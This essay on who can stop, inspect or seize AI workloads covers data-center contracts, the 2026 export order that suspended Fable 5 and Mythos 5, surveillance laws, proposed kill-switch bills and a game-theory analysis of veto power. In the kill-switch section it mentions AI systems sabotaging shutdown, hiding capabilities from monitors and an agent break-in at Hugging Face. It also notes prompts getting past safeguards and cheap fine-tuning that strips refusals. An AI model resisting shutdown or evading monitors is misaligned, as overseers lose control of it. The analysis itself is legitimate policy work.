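Most of Anthropic's other suppliers have agreed to stricter terms than SpaceX. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable except for a serious breach that the other side fails to correct, according to a Data Center Dynamics report cited by Infobae. In return, Anthropic has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, put these commitments at $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years. The SpaceX agreements could cost more than any one of these in about three years, yet SpaceX is the supplier that can leave most easily. Anthropic can leave just as easily, which may suit it because it doesn't know how much computing it will need in 2028.

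Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing, own shares in the company, sell its models and build rival ones. Anthropic's confidential filing, seen by Reuters, warns investors that relying on so few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest" and could reduce its access to computing. The prospectus also describes failing to secure enough computing as a significant risk to training and offering its models. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that a supplier has withheld anything.

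A supplier that also competes with its customer can harm that customer without breaching a contract. It can decline to sell additional capacity, give its own models priority when new chips arrive, or let an agreement expire. A non-cancelable contract covers only the machines and years specified in it, but a fast-growing lab depends just as much on machines it hasn't ordered yet.

Anthropic has responded by seeking to control more of the arrangement itself. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips directly and places them in dedicated facilities. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes how this separates Anthropic's commitments for buildings from its commitments for hardware. If Anthropic or its contractor also runs the servers, no competing cloud company holds the BMC passwords or controls the control plane.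 The partners could still cut the power at the breakers, but a landlord with no AI model of its own has less reason to do so.

### Project Nimbus

Israel's government did the opposite of SpaceX and tried to forbid its suppliers from using their technical control at all. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to Israeli ministries and other public bodies, including the military. A reporter asked that year whether the companies could shut down the service under pressure from boycott campaigners. Zviel Ganz, a finance ministry lawyer, said that the tender ruled this out and that the companies also couldn't refuse service to particular government bodies.

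In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel violates their terms of service. The companies would reportedly face financial penalties and legal action if they cut off or restricted access. Microsoft, which wasn't part of Nimbus, had disabled services for Unit 8200 a month earlier. Under the reported terms, the same decision by Google or Amazon would have breached the contract.

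Google has long said that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That is hard to reconcile with the leaked documents, unless the policy applies but Google gave up its usual power to enforce it by suspending service. After the reports, Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations was categorically wrong, and Amazon denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality duties. Both companies were mainly responding to a different allegation, about secret court orders. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless, and declined to disclose the contract's terms. Because the contract isn't public, the evidence for the ban on suspension is the leaked documents and Ganz's remarks, which agree.

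Such a ban discourages the companies from disabling an Israeli account but doesn't prevent it, because their engineers could still use the same command as for any other account. The contract's value alone may not be much of a deterrent. Spread over an initial term of seven years and two suppliers, $1.2 billion is less than $100 million a year for each, while AWS alone had sales of more than $100 billion in 2024. A public breach would worry every other government that buys from them, which probably matters more. Israel also has a protection that few customers have, because both companies built data centers for the project on its territory, where its courts and police can reach the buildings and the staff.

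The leaked documents describe another clause, for cases where a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell anyone. The company would signal the order by paying Israel a sum based on the foreign country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the order forbade even that signal, the company would pay 100,000 shekels. Lawyers the Guardian consulted doubted that American courts would accept this as compliance with a secrecy order. The payment would let Israel know that a foreign government had its data, but it wouldn't show which data or prevent the copying.

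## Government orders and the operators who carry them out

A contract gives a company reasons not to use its control over AI workloads. A government can order the company to use that control, and can punish refusal with fines or prison. But the people carrying out the order can do only what their access and tools allow.

Officials sometimes seize servers themselves. In June 2011, FBI agents searched a data center in Reston, Virginia, for the servers of one client of DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company. They took three whole racks, which knocked unrelated websites offline. DigitalOne's chief executive told The New York Times that the agents had perhaps mistaken a rack for a single server. Agents who don't know a data center can still stop its machines, but they will struggle to single out one tenant or keep anything running, so a government needs the operator for those tasks.

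### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a government directive about both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Gokkoyun (2026), reporting for the news agency Anadolu, dates the shutdown of both models to the same day, which means it happened less than seven hours after the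 directive arrived.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to a foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter didn't tell Anthropic to switch anything off. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national inside the country access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license and takes effect without a public rule. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two laws as the letter's legal grounds, a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation that lets the department require licenses for specific exports.

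Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't block only the people the order covered. Its systems sort requests by account, and an account doesn't show a user's citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States. National Law Review points out that many requests come from customers' own software, such as a sales platform or a coding tool, so the person behind a request may never log in to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Cutting off too many people lost Anthropic revenue and goodwill, but knowingly serving some foreigners could have been a crime, because willful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison.

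The way access came back supports this explanation. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could match the listed organizations to accounts, and it restored their access. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, and the company said it would re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

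The order worked even though people disputed its factual and legal basis. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into finding software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. Anthropic said that in its own tests every model, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export office, said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. House members wrote to the department on June 18 that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says the law is unsettled on whether a provider "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply, since the weights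 stay in the data center. No court answered that question, because export law exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review and Anthropic complied while objecting.

The government could not turn off Fable 5 itself. It depended on Anthropic obeying the order and having kept the weights on machines the company controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people abroad would already have had copies and nobody could have carried out the order. If Anthropic had refused to obey, the department could have sent similar letters to the three cloud companies, which could have removed the model from their services or, as a last resort, suspended Anthropic's accounts.

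The government also obtained things that the license requirement didn't cover. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. It promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, and computing capacity for government testing and research. Some of this built on earlier cooperation, so the shutdown was only part of the reason for it.

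### Orders to inspect

A government can also order an operator to let it read a tenant's data. The tenant is much less likely to notice, because its workload keeps running and the operator often must keep the order secret.

The main US intelligence power of this kind is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It allows the government to compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, without a separate warrant for each person. A special court approves the program's rules every year but not the individual targets. A company that receives a directive must provide all the information, facilities or assistance that the collection requires, and must keep the collection secret.

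Until 2024 the law covered telephone and internet carriers, email services and similar companies. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company the government tried to use fell outside the law's definition, and a review court agreed in 2023. The published rulings hid the company's name and business, but The New York Times reported that it was a data center for cloud computing. In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which extended the definition to "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or could be used to. The act exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and some community facilities.

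That wording covers a company that only runs a data center building. Critics warned that it also covered many other businesses, including ordinary office landlords. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could drop that promise. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the definition, but Congress didn't do so that year.

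In the fictional case, the facility operator could let government technicians into the building to tap the fiber that leaves it. The tap would show mostly encrypted traffic, and the directive wouldn't give the facility operator any ability to decrypt it. The cloud operator could supply much more, including disks whose keys it holds. A directive to the facility operator is therefore most useful when the government doesn't want the tenant or the cloud operator to know, or needs physical access to a particular cable.

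Surveillance under Section 702 targets people, so the law fits a foreign user's conversations with a chatbot on American servers reasonably well. It fits a US lab's model weights poorly, because they aren't the communications of a foreigner abroad.

The 2024 law extended Section 702 only to April 20, 2026, and since then the wider definition has depended on what Congress has renewed. A lapse wouldn't end collection at once, because directives already in force can continue until the court's yearly approval runs out, which could be as late as 2027.

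The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communications and remote computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" for criminal investigations, wherever they store it. Congress passed it after a dispute over a 2013 warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft had argued that an American warrant didn't reach Ireland and won in an appeals court.

The CLOUD Act's test comes close to asking whether the company is technically able to get at the data. An American cloud operator's staff in Seattle can copy a disk in Frankfurt through the control plane, so a US warrant can cover that disk. An American landlord that only powers a German tenant's servers controls no data on them, and usually isn't a provider of the kind the Act covers. The Act's special procedure for asking a judge to cancel a demand that would break another country's law applies only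 to countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. The Act applies widely, since American companies operate nearly half, by value, of the sovereign computing projects that Richardson and colleagues counted.

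The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data, so if a customer keeps its own keys, investigators have to seek them from the customer.

### Orders to stop

Only when the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 stopped did it look for a company that could stop it. Several lawmakers have tried to require a working shutdown switch in advance, and their bills differ on who would control it. Texas can already make large sites leave the grid, but only to protect the power supply.

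The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train one of the most expensive models, and to be able to promptly shut down everything that customer used to train or run models. A cluster counted as large if its network ran at over 100 Gbit/s and its machines could in theory perform at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The fictional lab's 53,000 GPUs reach about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup>, so its cloud operator would have had these duties, but the facility operator, which runs only the building, would not.

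Cloud operators can already stop a customer's machines, so the bill would mostly have added identity checks, records and a tested procedure. Developers would have had a separate duty to be able to shut down their own models, so the operator and the developer could each have stopped the largest runs independently. Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, arguing that it could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous.

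The closest federal bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It would bind a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A covered system is one whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Although the sponsors refer to "developers", the definition doesn't require the company to have developed the model, so a cloud company that sells access to another firm's model might qualify. A bare-metal operator or a landlord wouldn't, because neither operates the model or offers it to anyone.

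Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system's inference, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
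- The system hid its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no access to the company's servers, so the company would carry out the order itself. The company would also have to preserve the model weights, and officials could inspect its sites to check that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and it could go to the federal appeals court in Washington. A request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order, and it would fail if the department didn't answer within five days.

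The fine would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine is about two weeks' income from the system for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, but about three and a half hours' income for a company earning $50 billion a year from it. For the larger company, the threat of a court order might matter more than the fine.

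The bill may not cover the two events that its sponsors cite. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents it as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 episode. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. In the Fable 5 case, people had used prompts to get past the model's safeguards. Nobody claimed that the model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused $100 million in damage. The bill would let the department revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but not the definition of an incident.

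A model that has disabled its company's shutdown mechanism would meet the bill's conditions for an order, but the order would go to that same company. The company would then need help from its cloud operator or the facility operator, and the bill does not require either to help. SB 1047 would have prepared the cloud operator for that case, but it would also have given more companies a reason to stop customers, sometimes by mistake.

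Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, saying the mandate was open-ended and asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

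| Bill | Who must keep a switch | Who could order its use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Operators of large clusters, and developers of the costliest models | A court, if the state attorney general sued | Dead since the governor's 2024 veto |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that operate and sell access to the costliest models | Homeland Security, after an incident | In a House committee |
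| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models | Nobody outside the company | Stalled in the Senate |

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could therefore halt a training run before anyone had used the model, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act focuses on systems already in service.

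Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cited an Associated Press survey in which members of both parties expected no AI bill to advance soon. Lieu, since elected to the House Democratic leadership, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Until one of these bills passes, officials who want to stop a model have to use laws written for other purposes, as Commerce did in June.

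### Orders to serve

A government can much more easily make a company stop a model than make it do good work against its will, because stopping a model takes little skill and even a reluctant company can hardly do it badly.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic's two restrictions on military use and to designate the company a supply chain risk. He carried out the second threat, so the first never reached a court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable.

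Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept a government order for national defense and fill it before other orders. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. If a company delays other customers' orders to comply, the Act protects it from their claims for damages. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Act once also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

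Commerce Department rules allow a company to reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under different terms. Neither argument is plainly wrong, and whether Anthropic could have rejected the order would have depended on how much work the order required.

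If the Pentagon had wanted only the legal right to ignore the restrictions, Anthropic's staff would not have had to do anything, because the department was already running Claude on its own systems. The order would have replaced a contract term and left the model's behavior unchanged, including any refusals it had learned in training.

Removing those refusals would have required Anthropic's engineers to retrain the model. The Act's priority power doesn't extend to employment contracts, so the engineers could have resigned. Those who stayed could have worked slowly or badly, and officials would have struggled to prove it because testing can't show everything a model will do.

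The government could have avoided this problem if it had held the weights in a form it could modify. In 2023, researchers led by Xiangyu Qi largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the fine-tuning service OpenAI offered customers. Newer models may be harder to alter this way. Even so, a small government team with the weights could probably have removed many refusals without Anthropic's help, though the government would still have depended on the company for the next model. Whether the Act could force a company to hand over weights that it doesn't sell is untested.

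Apple faced a similar demand in 2016. A federal magistrate judge ordered it to help the FBI get into the locked iPhone of an attacker in the San Bernardino, California, mass shooting. Apple would have had to write a weaker version of the phone's software and sign it with its own key, because the phone accepted only software signed with that key. The company refused. The FBI then got into the phone with an outsider's help and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether a judge could compel a company to build and sign such software.

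A government that formally seizes a business still needs the cooperation of the people who run it. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, his commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The Supreme Court struck down the seizure less than two months later.

A Defense Production Act order to a cloud operator would be easier to enforce than one to an AI lab. Renting out GPUs is the operator's ordinary business, so it couldn't claim that it doesn't offer the service, and officials would know within minutes whether the machines worked. In the fictional case, the cloud operator could reassign the lab's servers to the government, but the government wouldn't get the lab's model if the lab had encrypted its checkpoints. The Act would probably protect the operator if the lab sued.

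## The power to stop and the power to take over

In June 2026 the US government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with one letter to Anthropic. To use the models itself, it would have needed their weights, enough machines to run them and people who knew how. Companies that supply AI data centers can also stop a workload more easily than they can take it over. A workload runs only while it has power, cooling, servers, a network, software and, for inference, model weights. Whoever controls one of these can stop the workload if nobody else can supply a replacement in time. Taking the workload over requires controlling all of them at once, or getting the cooperation of whoever controls the rest.

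Veto power is the ability to stop a workload. Commandeering power is the ability to use the machines, or the workload itself, for one's own purposes.

### Winning and blocking coalitions

Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve together, makes this difference precise. For a given workload, a winning coalition is a group of parties that can run it even if everyone else refuses to cooperate. A blocking coalition is a group whose refusal leaves the others unable to run it. A party has veto power if it forms a blocking coalition by itself, and commandeering power if it forms a winning coalition by itself. Cooperation can be passive, as when a facility operator leaves the power on.

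In the fictional case, the facility operator has the power and cooling, the cloud operator has the servers and the network, and the lab has the only keys to its encrypted weights. The lab's model can run only if all three cooperate, so any one of them can stop it.

Suppose the lab also rents capacity at a second site, which has a different facility operator and enough free machines for the whole workload. The table shows how this changes the coalitions, and what happens if the chips need regular permission from their vendor to keep working.

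| Arrangement | Smallest groups that can run the model | Smallest groups that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One site | All three parties | Any one party |
| Two sites, same cloud operator | Lab, cloud operator and either facility operator | Lab; cloud operator; both facility operators together |
| Two sites, each with its own cloud operator | Lab and both operators of either site | Lab; one operator from each site together |
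| One site, chips that must check in | All three parties and the vendor | Any one of the four |
| Two sites, same cloud operator, chips that must check in | Lab, cloud operator, vendor and either facility operator | Lab; cloud operator; vendor; both facility operators together |

With the second site, neither facility operator can block the model alone. If one cuts power at its breakers, the lab can restart the model at the other site. The cloud operator can still block the model alone as long as it runs both sites. If each site has its own cloud operator, blocking the model takes one operator from each site, such as the facility operator of one and the cloud operator of the other.

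NVIDIA has no veto today because its data center GPUs don't have to check in with the company. Requiring them to check in would give NVIDIA a veto. A second site wouldn't remove that veto unless it used another company's chips, and the lab would then have to adapt its software to them.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, puts numbers on these positions. It assumes that the parties agree to cooperate one at a time, in random order. A party's index is the share of orders in which its agreement completes a winning coalition. With one site, the last of the three parties to agree always completes it, so each has an index of about 33%. With two sites and one cloud operator, four parties can agree in 24 different orders. A given facility operator completes the coalition only if the lab and the cloud operator have already agreed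 and the other facility operator hasn't, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Its index falls to about 8%, while those of the lab and the cloud operator rise to about 42% each. If the chips at both sites must also check in, the vendor's index rises from zero to 30%, the same as the lab's and the cloud operator's, and each facility operator has 5%. The index treats every order as equally likely and ignores money, so it gives only a rough idea of bargaining strength.

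A second site removes a facility operator's veto over a lab's work only if it has enough spare capacity to take over that work. Keeping an identical site idle would double the lab's bill of about $153 million a month. Inference needs a smaller reserve because copies of the model work independently. If the lab rents 50 MW at each of three sites, any two can carry the full load, so no single facility operator can block the service. The reserve then costs about $77 million a month instead of $153 million. Splitting up a conventional training run this way is much harder because the run needs a large cluster in one place.

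Even with an empty site and a recent checkpoint, moving takes time, and the lab loses about $5.1 million worth of computing each day it has no machines. Veto power therefore lasts only until a substitute is running. A utility has almost no veto power while the data center's generators have fuel. A landlord may have it for up to two years if its tenant has to wait for a new 100 MW site, based on the industry benchmark that SpaceX cites.

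### Taking the machines without taking the model

Running the lab's model requires the lab, the facility operator and the cloud operator, but the two operators can run other workloads on the same machines without the lab. SpaceX fills both operator roles at its Colossus sites, so it doesn't need Anthropic's cooperation to reassign the machines Anthropic rents there. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily give the capacity to other customers because computing for frontier AI is scarce.

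SpaceX was denying any dependence on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make redeployment sound easy, but the claim is plausible. SpaceX has reportedly had trouble combining Colossus 1 with its other sites, so finding another customer for inference might be easier than using the site for its own largest training runs. A commentator quoted in Fortune doubted that SpaceX could easily compete with Amazon for large customers such as governments, which choose data centers mainly by location. Colossus 1 is one huge site in Memphis, while Amazon has data centers around the world.

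SpaceX's claim concerns the GPUs, not Anthropic's model, Claude. If the agreements ended, SpaceX would have the machines but not the model, and Anthropic would need other machines to run Claude.

Whether an operator could also keep the model depends mostly on who holds the encryption keys. If only the lab does, the operators have working GPUs but can't use the encrypted weights. If the lab leaves unencrypted weights on the cloud operator's storage, the two operators can run the model without the lab's help or consent.

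Taking machines also affects the owner differently from taking a model. A GPU that runs full time for a new customer is no longer available to the lab, so the lab notices the loss. A copied model can run for the lab and the thief at once. Game theorists call a game "proper" if two separate groups can never both win. Control of a particular set of machines is proper in this sense, but control of a copied model is not. The lab can shut down its own copy, but only the parties that supply the thief's machines can shut down the stolen copy.

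Protecting a workload against vetoes can therefore make the model easier to take over. If the lab places readable weights with a second cloud operator, the first operator can no longer stop the model on its own, but two sets of companies can run it without the lab. Encrypting the weights with keys that the lab controls reduces this risk, though an operator with physical access to the servers may be able to defeat the encryption.

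### Threats, costs and staff

A party that can only stop a workload may still get what it wants by threatening to stop it. Suppose the facility operator threatens to open the breakers unless the lab meets a demand. The lab would need 60 days to find other machines and would lose $5.1 million a day, or about $307 million in total. If it sees a 10% chance that the operator means it, the lab could reasonably pay up to about $31 million to remove the threat. In general, giving in makes sense when *pD* > *K*, where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *D* is the damage and *K* is the cost of giving in. With a second site that could take over in two days, the damage would fall to about $10 million and the reasonable payment to about $1 million.

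The party making the threat may have much less at stake. If rent is $150 per kilowatt per month, the facility operator would lose about $15 million a month by cutting off the hall, a tenth of what the lab pays for its computing. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which the supplier of a small but irreplaceable part can demand a share of the value of the whole.

Such a threat can turn the power to stop work into something close to the power to take it over. The facility operator could demand the lab's weights, or insist that it run a particular job. Every layer would still be cooperating, but not voluntarily. The threat works best when compliance is easy to check, as with a payment or a file. It works badly for skilled work, because a lab can train a poor model and blame bad luck. The lab can also refuse, which leaves the facility operator with an empty hall. If there is only one site,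 the other parties can threaten to use their vetoes too.

Elon Musk's remark about reclaiming SpaceX's computing if Anthropic's AI harms humanity is too vague to extract a particular concession, but it could make Anthropic cautious about anything he might object to. He also had some influence before the deal. In posts that Willison reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they try to make Claude good for humanity, and was then comfortable with the lease. A supplier can thus make its approval of a customer's safety work a condition of supply without mentioning a shutdown.

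Whoever carries out a threat usually loses revenue and the trust of other customers, which makes many threats hard to believe. Dropping Anthropic would reportedly cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue until it found new customers. But these losses are less likely to deter a company that has other buyers waiting, competes with its customer or is acting under a government order. The power cut at Rhodium's bitcoin mine shows that a host may go ahead despite a long contract and the prospect of a lawsuit.

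Skilled staff are also a layer of control, and they matter more for taking over a workload than for stopping it. A manager needs one willing person with access to the breakers to shut down a hall. Running the lab's training job takes network engineers, hardware technicians and researchers to deal with frequent failures. If enough of them refuse to work for a new owner, they can block a takeover, even though each is replaceable.

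### Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2023

Microsoft came unusually close to having every layer of a partner's AI business. In a July 2022 email, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained to colleagues that Microsoft was "a very thin layer on top of NVIDIA" while OpenAI had all the intellectual property. He wanted Microsoft to own the chips, the infrastructure, the rights to the underlying models and the know-how, and to have a model team that was always self-sufficient. He wrote that the spending made no sense if Microsoft did "not have control of destiny". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *OpenAI x Microsoft*.

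By November 2023, Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and had committed $13 billion to the company. Three people familiar with the deal said its contracts gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, copies of the source code for its key systems, and the model weights, according to *How Microsoft's Satya Nadella Kept the 'Best Bromance in Tech' Alive* (The New York Times, 2023). Microsoft had also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to trial testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra (2026). But it had no direct influence over the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI.

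On Friday, November 17, that board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only minutes before the public announcement. By the next day, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers for a new company for people who left OpenAI, according to court documents described by California Insider. On Sunday night, Microsoft hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board brought Altman back.

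In 2023, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella told New York magazine's podcast On With Kara Swisher that customers would have nothing to worry about if OpenAI disappeared the next day. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said, adding that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue. He described Microsoft's position as "below them, above them, around them", and gave its work on low-level software, tools and infrastructure as examples. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Musk's lawyer put that phrase to him in May 2026 as a sign that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella testified that he had meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI if OpenAI had collapsed.

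The crisis can be described as a game between OpenAI's board, Microsoft and OpenAI's staff. The workload is the continuing development of OpenAI's models.

| Group | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Board and staff | Models, code and people | Computing on the necessary scale, without Microsoft |
| Board and Microsoft | Models, code and computing | Most of the people who built the models |
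| Microsoft and staff | Computing, people, and copies of the models and code | OpenAI's name, its customers and the board's consent |

Microsoft and the staff were the only two parties that could plausibly have continued without the third. The board had the legal authority to fire Altman, but on this reading it couldn't stop the work from continuing elsewhere. Five days after the firing, it voted to reinstate him. Piedmont Exedra reports that Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to fire Altman, later testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

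Nobody tested whether Microsoft could have carried on. Nadella had a strong incentive to reassure customers and investors, and his actions suggest he was less sure about the people than about the machines. He told Swisher that any organization depends on its "human capital", and he testified that he worried about employees leaving en masse. He had tried to keep Altman and Brockman from starting or joining a rival because, he said in court, "We wanted to hang on to the band". Microsoft's own staff could perhaps have kept the existing models running, but building their successors would have been much harder without OpenAI's researchers.

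Public accounts of the crisis don't show Microsoft threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing. Doing so would have hurt Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's models into its own products. Nadella also told the court that one of Microsoft's aims in the partnership was to grow its cloud business, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. It is unclear whether Microsoft's job offers amounted to pressure on the board. Musk alleges in his lawsuit that Microsoft helped to engineer a "coup". Nadella said he made the offers because employees were already planning to leave, and he had told Swisher that he would work with whatever leadership the board chose. The offers could have both given those employees somewhere to go and put pressure on the board, since employees can threaten to leave much more credibly when another company has promised them jobs.

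Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors, a matter on which suppliers are rarely consulted. On November 21, Altman asked in a group chat whether Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, would be acceptable to Nadella. "No," Nadella replied, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, added "Strong strong no". Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. Microsoft had no formal right to reject directors, and the messages don't show who made the final decisions.

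OpenAI has since reduced its dependence on Microsoft's machines. In 2025 it signed large computing agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, which gave it alternatives its board didn't have in 2023.

### Who holds which power

The next table applies the four powers to the parties in the fictional case, where the lab rents bare-metal servers without confidential computing.

| Party | Stop | Inspect | Reassign | Copy out |
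|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Only when the batteries and generators run out | The site's power use | No | No |
| Facility operator | Yes, within seconds | Power and heat, which may reveal training | Power and space at once; servers only after days or weeks of work | Disks it can remove; memory only with a difficult physical attack |
| Cloud operator | Yes, within minutes | Power and traffic; unencrypted storage; possibly memory | Yes | Yes, for any data it can reach |
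| Chip or firmware vendor | No, unless the chips must check in | Only through software that someone installs | No | Only with harmful firmware that someone installs |
| Carrier | Remote inference, and training that depends on its links | Timing and volume of encrypted traffic | No | Only encrypted traffic |
| Lab | Yes, its own workload | Yes | Only between its own jobs | Yes |
| Government | Through any company that obeys, or by seizing the machines | Through a company that has access | Through the cloud operator | Through a company that has access |

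The lab's encryption would not affect the cloud operator's ability to stop or reassign workloads, but it would weaken the operator's ability to inspect them or copy them out. If the lab ran its own site, it would also have the powers of the facility operator and the cloud operator.

The facility operator can act fastest but knows very little about what it is stopping, and can't tell a hospital's model from one that helps a criminal. The cloud operator usually knows more, and the lab knows most. Confidential computing widens this gap because it hides dangerous and legitimate workloads from the operator equally well.

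### Vetoes as a check on concentrated power

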